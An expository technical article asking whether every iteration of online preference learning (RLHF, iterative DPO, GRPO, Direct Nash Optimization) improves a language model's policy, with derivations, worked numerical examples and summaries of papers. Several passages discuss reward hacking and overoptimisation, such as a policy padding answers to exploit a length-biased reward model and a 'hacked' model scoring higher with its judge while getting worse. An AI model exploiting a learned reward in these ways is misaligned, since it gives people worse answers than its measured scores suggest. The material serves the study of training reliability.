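# Does every iteration of online preference learning improve the policy?

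## What does it mean for every iteration to improve the policy?

Online preference learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons. The model writes several answers to each prompt, people or other models pick the better answer, training shifts the model towards the chosen answers, and the loop repeats with the new model. It is the repeated form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective in RLHF as "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop". *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 and the Claude models both went through such a loop, with human comparisons arriving in weekly batches.

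No theorem guarantees that every iteration of online preference learning, as laboratories practise it, improves the policy. People expect it to because each iteration rewards better answers. Some researchers build that expectation into their methods, and some advertise improvement at every iteration as a feature. Whether the expectation holds in a given run depends a good deal on how improvement is measured.

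### The loop

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. The policy after iteration $t$ is $\pi_t$, where an iteration is one full pass of sampling, labelling and training, which may contain thousands of gradient updates. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual arrangement "batched on-policy". Each iteration collects a whole dataset from the current policy and may train on it for several epochs, so the policy can change a lot before it is sampled again.

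Suppose the prompt asks why the Moon has phases. Response A explains the changing angle of the sunlight, response B blames the Earth's shadow, and a labeller picks A. To get a training signal out of that choice, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring A is a logistic function of a difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

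Here $r^*$ is the true reward, a score that stands for what the labellers want and that nobody observes. The model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks; it supplies a convenient likelihood. Maximising that likelihood over a set of labelled pairs, with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one, gives the learned reward:

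$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, it gives the labeller's choice of A a probability of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$. The gradient then pushes A's score up and B's down, each with strength $1 - 0.43 = 0.57$. If A had already scored three points higher than B, the strength would have been about 0.05.

In the older form of the loop, reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the learned reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy:

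$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised, so a large $\beta$ means small updates. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact solution to this problem: $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its learned reward divided by $\beta$, then renormalises. If A's learned reward exceeds B's by 0.5 and $\beta$ is also 0.5, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Real training only approximates this reweighting, since nobody can enumerate all the responses.

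The new policy then produces new pairs. In the version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each iteration adds a newly labelled pair to the dataset, keeps all the earlier ones, and refits the reward to the whole dataset. There are other ways to combine old and new comparisons, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats this choice as a separate design question, on the grounds that the effects of a reward model compound over iterations.

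The other main form, iterative DPO, drops the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the exact solution round, so that the policy itself expresses a reward. A response's reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of its probabilities under the policy and the reference, plus a normalising term. That awkward term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves an objective in the policy alone:

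$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

In the Moon pair again, suppose the policy starts at the reference. Both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability of the labeller's choice is one half, and the gradient raises the log-probability of A relative to that of B. Once A is twice as likely as under the reference and B half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$, the implied probability is still only 0.53, so the gradient is nearly as strong as at the start. The objective depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It can therefore rise while A and B both become less likely, provided B's log-probability falls faster, and the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody has compared.

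Methods differ in what they do between rounds. Yang and colleagues sample eight responses per instruction, have an annotator label selected pairs, and keep the same reference policy throughout. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) instead resets the reference to the latest model at the start of each iteration. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a scheme in which a preference model fitted beforehand picks the best and worst of each batch, so training again relies on a learned judge even though the policy update itself no longer needs one.

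### The assumption and its weaker relatives

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts. The expected reward of a policy is the average true reward of its responses,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big],$$

and monotone improvement is the claim that

$$J(\pi_{t+1}) \ge J(\pi_t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The inequality compares each policy with its immediate predecessor and must hold at every iteration. Because $J$ is an average, it can rise even if the model gets worse on some prompts, such as arithmetic questions, while improving on others, such as cooking questions. The new policy also depends on chance, through the responses the old policy produced and the labellers' judgements of them, so a theorem might establish the inequality with high probability, or only on average over hypothetical repetitions of the run. Someone training a single model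 wants the high-probability guarantee.

A run can succeed by most standards without improving the policy at every iteration. Suppose the best achievable expected reward is 0.75, and a run produces expected rewards of 0.50, 0.62, 0.58, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.74, then settles near 0.75. The run converges, ends well above its start, and has a small average shortfall. But its improvement is not monotone, because expected reward falls from 0.62 to 0.58 and again from 0.71 to 0.69.

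The most common weaker guarantee is convergence. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) argues, in an abstract formulation, that online DPO converges to an optimal policy, but this doesn't rule out iterations that make the policy worse along the way. The two properties are independent, since a policy can also satisfy monotone improvement, in the sense of never getting worse, without approaching the optimum. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) constructs such a case with two responses, worth 1 and ½, and a reference policy that gives the better one with probability $\exp(-c/\beta)$ for some constant $c$. If $c$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, that would be about one response in 22,000. Almost every sampled pair then contains the worse response twice and provides no preference information, so with high probability online DPO can stay at the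 reference policy at every step, leaving the expected reward unchanged.

An even weaker claim is that the last policy beats the starting one. Many headline results have this form. For example, *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that two successive rounds of DPO raised a 10.7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 69.51 to 74.31, compared with 72.67 for a single round on the same data. Comparing the last policy with the first does not show whether every iteration improved it. The sum of the gains does not show this either. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain at iteration $t$ as $J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t)$ and proposes maximising the expected sum. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum equals the final expected reward minus the initial one, and a run can maximise it even if some of the gains are negative.

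Finally, regret is the gap between the best achievable $J$ and $J(\pi_t)$, and theorists usually bound its total or its average over iterations. The idea predates language-model training. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) proves a regret bound for a learner that sees which of two options a user prefers, and tests the algorithm on web search. Such a bound doesn't limit how the regret is distributed across iterations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average regret over a hundred iterations is 0.05, the total is 5, which could come from five iterations with a regret of 1 and ninety-five with none.

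### Four things that papers call improvement

Nobody can compute $J$ for real users, because nobody knows $r^*$, so experimenters use a substitute for it. Sun and colleagues use a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, which they call the "Ground-Truth Judge", both to label the training pairs and to score the trained policy. Yang and colleagues do the same with a preference model called PairRM, their gold reward model. Experimenters can then estimate the "true" reward on as many prompts as they like, but a higher reward only means that the policy has improved by that judge's standard. Yang and colleagues therefore also have GPT-4 evaluate the results, and count a model as "hacked" if its gold-model score rises while its GPT-4 evaluation gets worse.

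Reinforcement learning optimizes the learned reward averaged over the policy's responses, so this average is what gets plotted during training. Suppose a plain answer has a true reward of 1.0 and a padded one 0.7, but the reward model, fitted to labellers who tended to prefer longer answers, scores them 1.0 and 1.3. If the policy goes from padding half its answers to padding four-fifths of them, its average learned reward rises from 1.15 to 1.24, while its expected true reward falls from 0.85 to 0.76. Learned rewards are also hard to compare across iterations when each iteration refits the reward model. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, and a score of 1.24 from one reward model need not be better than 1.10 from the next.

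The full training objective, reward minus the KL penalty, can rise while $J$ falls, even if it uses the true reward instead of the learned one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with expected reward 0.90 at a divergence of 5 from the reference has an objective value of 0.40. Moving back to a divergence of 2 with an expected reward of 0.80 raises that value to 0.60. An optimiser with a fixed reference will give up reward for lower divergence in this way whenever an earlier iteration has moved the policy too far from the reference. If each iteration resets the reference, the objective itself changes, so its values at successive iterations come from different functions.

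Win rate is the share of comparisons that a policy's responses win against those of a fixed model or the policy's predecessor. It is the easiest of the four to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread, because it ignores most of the margin between responses. Suppose the old policy always gives a response with reward 1, while the new one gives a response with reward 2 nine times in ten and a dangerous response with reward −12 the rest of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new policy wins about 66 per cent of comparisons, but expected reward falls from 1 to 0.6. Sun and colleagues report average reward and win rate over the starting checkpoint as separate metrics.

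Whether a policy has improved also depends on which opponent it is compared with. Rosset and colleagues note that preferences can run in a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, so that no reward function fits them. A policy that moved from a to c, then to b, then back to a would beat its predecessor at every step but end up where it started.

### Where the assumption does work

The most explicit criticism of the assumption that every iteration improves the policy comes from image generation. Some methods avoid the cost of labelling by treating a demonstrated example as the winner of each pair and a sample from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as the loser, without anyone comparing the two. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) object in *SePPO* that such methods "cannot guarantee" that the earlier checkpoint's sample is worse than what the current model would produce.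 They name DITTO as one method that assumes earlier checkpoints produce worse samples. If the assumption is false for some pair, training pushes the model away from a sample better than its own.

Their experiment gives the objection some support. They trained the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 for seven iterations, saving a checkpoint every 30 updates. Test scores rose and then fell when the reference samples always came from the initial model, and were unstable when the samples came from the latest checkpoint. They conclude that "the reference model is not always inferior to the current model". To address this, they compare the probabilities that the two models give the demonstrated image. If the older model gives it a higher probability, training treats that model's sample as something to learn from. This checks the assumption only roughly, because a model may give a high probability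 to one good image and still generate poor ones.

For language models, Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption when they reset the reference policy. They argue that each successive reference is "more and more aligned" and so sets a stricter lower bound for the next round. But the bound is on the log-ratio $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ over a fixed set of preference pairs, which is very different from the expected reward of what the model writes. The mean log-ratio was −38.60 for the starting model and −25.10 after one round. It jumped to 84.35 after the second round, which trained on the same pairs used for the measurement, and Kim and colleagues attribute the jump to probable overfitting. Their method also works through existing data in chunks, so it relies on the assumption without running the online loop.

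*Just Say What You Want* bases its training schedule on the assumption that each iteration improves the policy. Later iterations train on pairs that are closer in quality, on the grounds that the policy "increasingly learns human preferences" and no longer needs the easier pairs. The schedule stays the same even if an iteration goes badly.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that arises when a model generates and judges its own responses. The chosen and rejected responses grow alike, and the training signal fades. In the paper's runs, the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The method therefore looks for rejected responses from the initial model and chosen responses from a temporary "future" model, trained one step ahead. The initial model's worst response replaces the current model's worst only if it scores lower, and the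 future model's best replaces the current model's best only if it scores higher. The current model assigns these scores, so the method doesn't assume that later policies are better, but it does assume that the current model can judge which responses are better.

Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward model reflects human preference and that "optimizing the RPO objective improves the policy", where RPO is their name for their general framework. They don't discuss whether this is guaranteed. Wang, Li and colleagues, writing about reinforcement learning with rewards from answer-checkers and other task feedback, say explicitly that improving the local objective on sampled responses "does not guarantee that the resulting policy is better than its predecessor". Achiam (2016) had already raised this concern for reinforcement learning more broadly in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*,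 which called it a key problem that practical updates may fail to improve performance or may degrade it, and proposed maximising a lower bound on the improvement instead.

Other papers claim the property for their own algorithms. Rosset and colleagues write in their abstract that Direct Nash Optimization "enjoys monotonic improvement across iterations", and more cautiously in their introduction that it "can improve monotonically". They work with general preferences, where a true reward need not exist, so their claim is not necessarily about $J$. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves $J(\pi_{t+1}) \ge J(\pi_t)$ for a procedure that uses a given, positive reward and an exact computation. Practical training has to approximate that computation by sampling.

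## If the reward is known exactly, does every iteration help?

Suppose the true reward of every response were known and each new policy could be computed exactly, with no sampling and no limit on what the network can represent. Then each iteration of exponential reweighting that starts from the latest policy would improve that policy or leave it unchanged. A short proof shows this and gives the size of each gain, but the proof no longer holds if training keeps returning to an older reference policy.

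### The gain is a covariance

Fix a prompt, and write $w(y) = \exp(r^*(y)/\beta)$ for the weight that the update gives each response, so that $\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,w(y)/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]$. The new expected reward is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^* w]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]$, and subtracting the old one gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^*] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^* w] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^*]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r^*, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]}.$$

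The denominator is positive, and the covariance is never negative. If two responses $y$ and $y'$ are drawn independently from $\pi_t$, the covariance equals half the average of $(r^*(y) - r^*(y'))(w(y) - w(y'))$. The response with the higher reward also has the higher weight, so this product is never negative.

If three responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and true rewards 1, 0 and −1, the expected reward is 0.40. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which average 1.796 under the current policy. The new probabilities are 0.757, 0.223 and 0.020, and the expected reward rises to 0.74. The identity gives the same gain, since the covariance of 0.604 divided by the average weight of 1.796 is 0.336. The middle response loses probability even though its weight is 1, because the average weight is higher.

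The inequality holds for each prompt separately, so an exact update can't make arithmetic answers worse while making cooking answers better. It also holds for every value of $\beta$, which affects only the size of the step. In the example, the expected reward reaches only 0.44 with $\beta = 10$ but almost 1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

The argument holds for any weight that never falls as the true reward rises, not just the exponential, so an update requires only the correct ranking of the responses to a prompt. A learned reward that ranks them wrongly can make the covariance negative.

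The size of the gain depends on how much the reward varies across the policy's responses. The update can be made gradually, moving through policies proportional to $\pi_t \exp(s\,r^*)$ as $s$ grows from 0 to $1/\beta$. Expected reward then rises with $s$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the intermediate policy. In the example, this variance falls from 0.44 to 0.24 during the update, and its average equals the gain, 0.336. If all of a policy's responses have the same reward, the update gains nothing, even if that reward is low.

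### Retraining on the winners

The same mathematics describes a process that nobody designed to maximise reward. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for a prompt, the user picks a favourite to enlarge, and favourites end up in datasets that later models train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop. In each round, the current model generates $K$ samples, and a user picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model then trains by maximum likelihood on the picks alone, without access to the rewards or the losing samples. With $K = 2$, the user's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model.

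As $K$ grows without limit, one round becomes exponential reweighting with $\beta = 1$. A small $K$ makes the update gentler, since no sample's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$. For any $K$, provided that the reward has an upper limit $r_{\max}$ and that the new model fits the picks perfectly, Ferbach and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}.$$

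In the three-response example with $K = 2$, the average of $e^r$ starts at 1.80 and rises to 2.06 after one round, above the lower bound of 1.96. Expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.59, compared with 0.74 in the limit of large $K$.

The bound concerns the exponentiated reward rather than the reward itself. Replacing a certain reward of 1 with an even chance of 2 or −0.5 raises the average of $e^r$ from 2.7 to 4.0 but lowers the average of $r$ from 1 to 0.75, so the lemma alone does not rule out a fall in $J$. The covariance argument shows that expected reward cannot fall either, because under this choice model a sample's chance of being picked rises with its reward for every $K$.

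The gains must shrink towards zero, because the average of $e^r$ can never exceed $e^{r_{\max}}$. Each round adds at least a fixed multiple of the variance to that average, so the variances over all rounds have a finite sum and must also shrink towards zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the initial policy restricted to the highest-reward samples, provided the initial policy gave them some probability. Samples tied for the highest reward keep their relative odds. The highest reward here is the highest among responses the initial model could already produce, since reweighting can't create a response whose probability was zero.

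Mixing the original data back in at every round prevents this collapse but weakens the guarantee. With mixing, Ferbach and colleagues prove only that every later policy has a higher average $e^r$ than the initial one, not that each policy improves on the one before it.

### Resetting the reference or holding it fixed

If each iteration resets the reference to the latest policy, the weights multiply. After $t$ exact updates,

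$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r^*(y)/\beta\big).$$

This is also the solution of a single KL-penalised problem with the original reference and a penalty weight of $\beta/t$. Ferbach and colleagues point out the equivalence for their own loop, where $t$ rounds with very large $K$ amount to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Resetting the reference ten times at $\beta = 1$ is in effect the same as training once at $\beta = 0.1$. The total penalty for moving away from the original reference therefore weakens with every round, even though the penalty weight within each round stays the same.

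If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, the first exact update already reaches the optimum, $\pi_0 \exp(r^*/\beta)$ after normalisation. The second iteration poses the same problem and gets the same answer. The three responses from before show the difference:

| Exact updates | Probabilities, reference reset | $J$, reference reset | $J$, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
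| 1 | 0.757, 0.223, 0.020 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.899, 0.097, 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.961, 0.038, 0.0005 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.985, 0.014, 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Both columns satisfy monotone improvement, but the fixed one does so trivially because its policy doesn't change after the first iteration. So when a real run with a fixed reference keeps improving after its first iteration, the reweighting can't be the reason. Either the new comparisons have improved the reward estimate, or the earlier iterations stopped short of the optimum and the later ones are getting closer to it.

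With a reset reference, the gains eventually shrink, but they can grow at first. In the earlier two-response case, where sampled training can stay stuck at the start, each exact update with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the better response by 148. Expected reward rises from 0.500 to 0.503, 0.75, and then 0.997. The second update gains more than the first because the reward variance is still growing during the first.

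Knowing the reward and solving each problem exactly is still not enough if the problem changes between iterations while the reference stays fixed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has this feature. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their rewards, after subtracting the mean, by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a version without clipping (a cap on how much each update can exploit a change in probability), in which an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate on a prompt, the exact solution at iteration $n$ has success rate

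$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.10, 0.76, 0.53 and 0.45, and then the success rate settles near 0.45.

The policy gets worse at the second and third iterations, even with a perfect reward and exact optimisation. When correct answers are rare, the standard deviation is small (0.3 here), so dividing by it inflates the reward and the first update moves the policy far from the reference. At a success rate of 0.76, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the reward is inflated less and the next update, which reweights the same fixed reference, produces a policy closer to it. The covariance identity still holds, but it compares each new policy with the reference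 rather than the previous policy, because the update reweights the reference. Mroueh accordingly proves that every fixed point of the recursion beats the reference.

Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Average success on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. On individual prompts, some success rates climbed quickly to 1 and others oscillated between checkpoints, as the recursion allows. Each of these rates is estimated from 50 samples, so part of that movement is noise.

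### Guarantees for decisions made one step at a time

Reinforcement learning had theorems about monotone improvement long before language models, and they guarantee less than the covariance identity does. They deal with an agent that takes many actions in sequence. For a language model, the state would be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action would be the next token. Improvement is harder to guarantee because changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches. An action that looked good under the old policy may lead to a state that the new policy handles badly.

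The basic quantity is the advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$, which measures how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, first consider always switching to the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the new policy can be worse by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much the agent values a reward one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 1.98, about twice the whole scale.

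In their remedy, conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows the greedy one with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. They prove a lower bound on the improvement, with a term proportional to $\alpha$ and a penalty that grows roughly as $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always helps if the greedy policy has a positive average advantage. The safe step can be tiny. With rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average advantage of 0.1, their formula gives $\alpha = 0.00025$ and guarantees a gain of 0.00125.

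Mixing policies is awkward for neural networks, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to any pair of policies:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \;\ge\; L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $J$ is the discounted total reward, $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). The surrogate $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the old policy's $J$ plus the new policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The penalty bounds the error from using these states instead of the ones the new policy visits.

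The right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$ when the policy doesn't change, so maximising it gives a value at least that high. The new policy's true $J$ is at least as high as that value, so $J$ never decreases. The proof assumes exact advantages, but the practical algorithm, TRPO, estimates everything from samples. It also replaces the theoretical penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, because Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty would make the steps very small. They say that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", based on their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games.

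If we treat a whole response as one action, the episode ends as soon as the model responds to the prompt. There are no later states, and the policy doesn't influence the prompts, so the surrogate is exact. Averaging the new policy's advantages over the prompts gives $J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$. The penalty in the formula also disappears, because a one-step problem has no future to discount and $\gamma$ can be set to 0. This is why exponential reweighting of whole responses can take steps of any size without lowering expected reward.

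Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, make the dependence on length explicit. For responses of up to $T$ tokens, without discounting, their penalty is

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest total variation distance at any token. It is zero at $T = 1$ and grows with the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sense of the scale: for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of just 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. The older discounted formula fares even worse. Language-model training normally uses $\gamma = 1$, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the permitted distance, $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, then shrinks to zero, so that the only update with a guarantee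 is no update.

The same change to the same model carries a penalty of 1,677 if each token counts as an action, but zero if the whole response does. The token-level surrogate adds up the relative changes in each token's probability, whereas the probability of the whole response changes by their product, and the penalty bounds the gap. Treating the whole response as one action avoids this gap, but the penalty disappears only if the expectation is computed exactly, and estimating it from samples is harder. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1 per cent more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, and an average over samples from the old policy then depends on a handful of extreme ratios.

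Practical algorithms don't enforce the token-level condition either. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability ratio beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues observe that raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 triggers this clipping, although it moves only about 0.01 of the distribution, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 and isn't clipped. They instead limit an estimate of the distance between the old and new distributions. *Trust Region Masking* proposes dropping whole sequences that violate the limit, to recover a guarantee that is still informative at modern sequence lengths.

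### A theorem for reasoning steps

Direct Advantage Policy Optimization treats a single reasoning step as the action, a unit between a token and a whole response. For the candidate steps, it fits $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to $A/\beta$ by least squares, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $A$ is a step's advantage under the reference policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, prove that the exact form of the method improves the policy monotonically, without requiring the update to be small.

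Unless all the advantages are zero, multiplying the reference probabilities by $\exp(A/\beta)$ gives targets that sum to more than 1, so no policy can match them exactly. Liu and colleagues show that the fitted policy falls short of its target at every action, so $A \ge \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Averaging both sides over the new policy's choices turns the right-hand side into $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The new policy's average advantage is therefore at least zero in every state. It may visit different states, but this doesn't matter because its choices are no worse on average in any of them.

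Equality holds only if the reference is already optimal for the penalised problem. Since the reference gives every step some probability, this means that all steps in any given state are equally good. This is the multi-step counterpart of zero variance. Until that point, each exact iteration with a reset reference strictly improves the policy. The theorem requires exact advantages, a policy class that can represent any distribution, and training data that include every state and every action with positive probability, though the data need not come from the current policy. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and reasoning steps many tokens long, no dataset comes close to including every action.

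In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a separately trained network estimates the advantages. They ran two iterations on each of two models, using 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark and resetting the reference between iterations. Accuracy on the MATH test problems rose both times for both models: from 41.9 to 46.9 to 50.5 per cent for Skywork-Math-LLama, and from 74.5 to 75.4 to 76.4 per cent for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. Skywork-Math-LLama also improved at each iteration on four other mathematics benchmarks, but Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct did not improve consistently on them. Its score on Minerva Math fell from 40.1 to 37.5 and then rose to 38.3, and its score on College Math rose from 41.6 to 42.2 and then fell to 41.2. These falls don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the training distribution and exact advantages, but two iterations on two models give it only weak support.

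### What Direct Nash Optimization proves

Rosset and colleagues claim monotonic improvement in the abstract of their paper on Direct Nash Optimization, but they prove less than that. Their method replaces the unknown reward with a win rate $r_t(x,y)$, the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from the current policy $\pi_t$. The target for the next policy is $\pi_t$ reweighted exponentially by this score, $\pi^\star_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \exp(r_t/\eta)$, where $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$.

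What they prove about improvement concerns this target. The target maximises its win rate against $\pi_t$ minus $\eta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. Keeping $\pi_t$ unchanged would score exactly 0.5, since a policy beats itself half the time, so the target scores at least that much. Therefore

$$P(\pi^\star_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; 0.5 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

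If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a response with a higher true reward has a higher win rate against any fixed opponent. The weights therefore rise with $r^*$, and by the covariance identity the exact update also raises $J$. In the three-response example, the win rates are 0.63, 0.41 and 0.22, and an update with $\eta = 1$ raises expected reward from 0.40 to 0.49. This requires exact preference probabilities but no access to the reward itself. If the preferences don't come from a common reward, the inequality guarantees only that each new policy beats the previous one, which can continue forever as the policy moves around a preference cycle.

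The learned policy $\pi_{t+1}$ only approximates the target. Rosset and colleagues write that if the approximation is accurate enough, "we could expect that the policy is monotonically improved". Their main theorem bounds the average squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the target. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and it grows when the sampled responses represent the relevant policies poorly.

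The two results can be combined because a win rate can't change by more than the total variation distance. The learned policy is guaranteed to beat its predecessor if its distance from the target is less than $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}$. In the example, that margin is only 0.009. The distance bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. As a run converges, its updates get smaller and the margin shrinks, so a fixed number of comparisons per iteration eventually becomes too few for the guarantee.

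Their convergence result applies to an average over the policies from all iterations, which they call unrealistic to deploy. The practical version of the algorithm instead returns the policy that did best on validation data, which would be unnecessary if the last policy were sure to be the best.

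## Why does the guarantee fail when the reward is learned?

Exact reweighting never lowers expected reward, because a response with a higher true reward always gets a larger weight. Real training takes its weights from the learned reward $\hat r$, and a mistake there can give the largest weight to a bad response. For a single prompt, with the latest policy as the reference, the covariance identity becomes

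$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}\big(r^*,\, e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The change in expected reward has the sign of the covariance, which can now be negative.

### One bad score

The three responses from before have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and true rewards 1, 0 and −1, with $\beta = 1$. If the reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third +3, the weights are 2.72, 1 and 20.1, and the new probabilities are 0.361, 0.106 and 0.533. Expected true reward falls from 0.40 to −0.17 because the worst response now makes up 53 per cent of samples, up from 10 per cent. Average learned reward rises from 0.80 to 1.96 in the same update, so this is overoptimisation in a single step.

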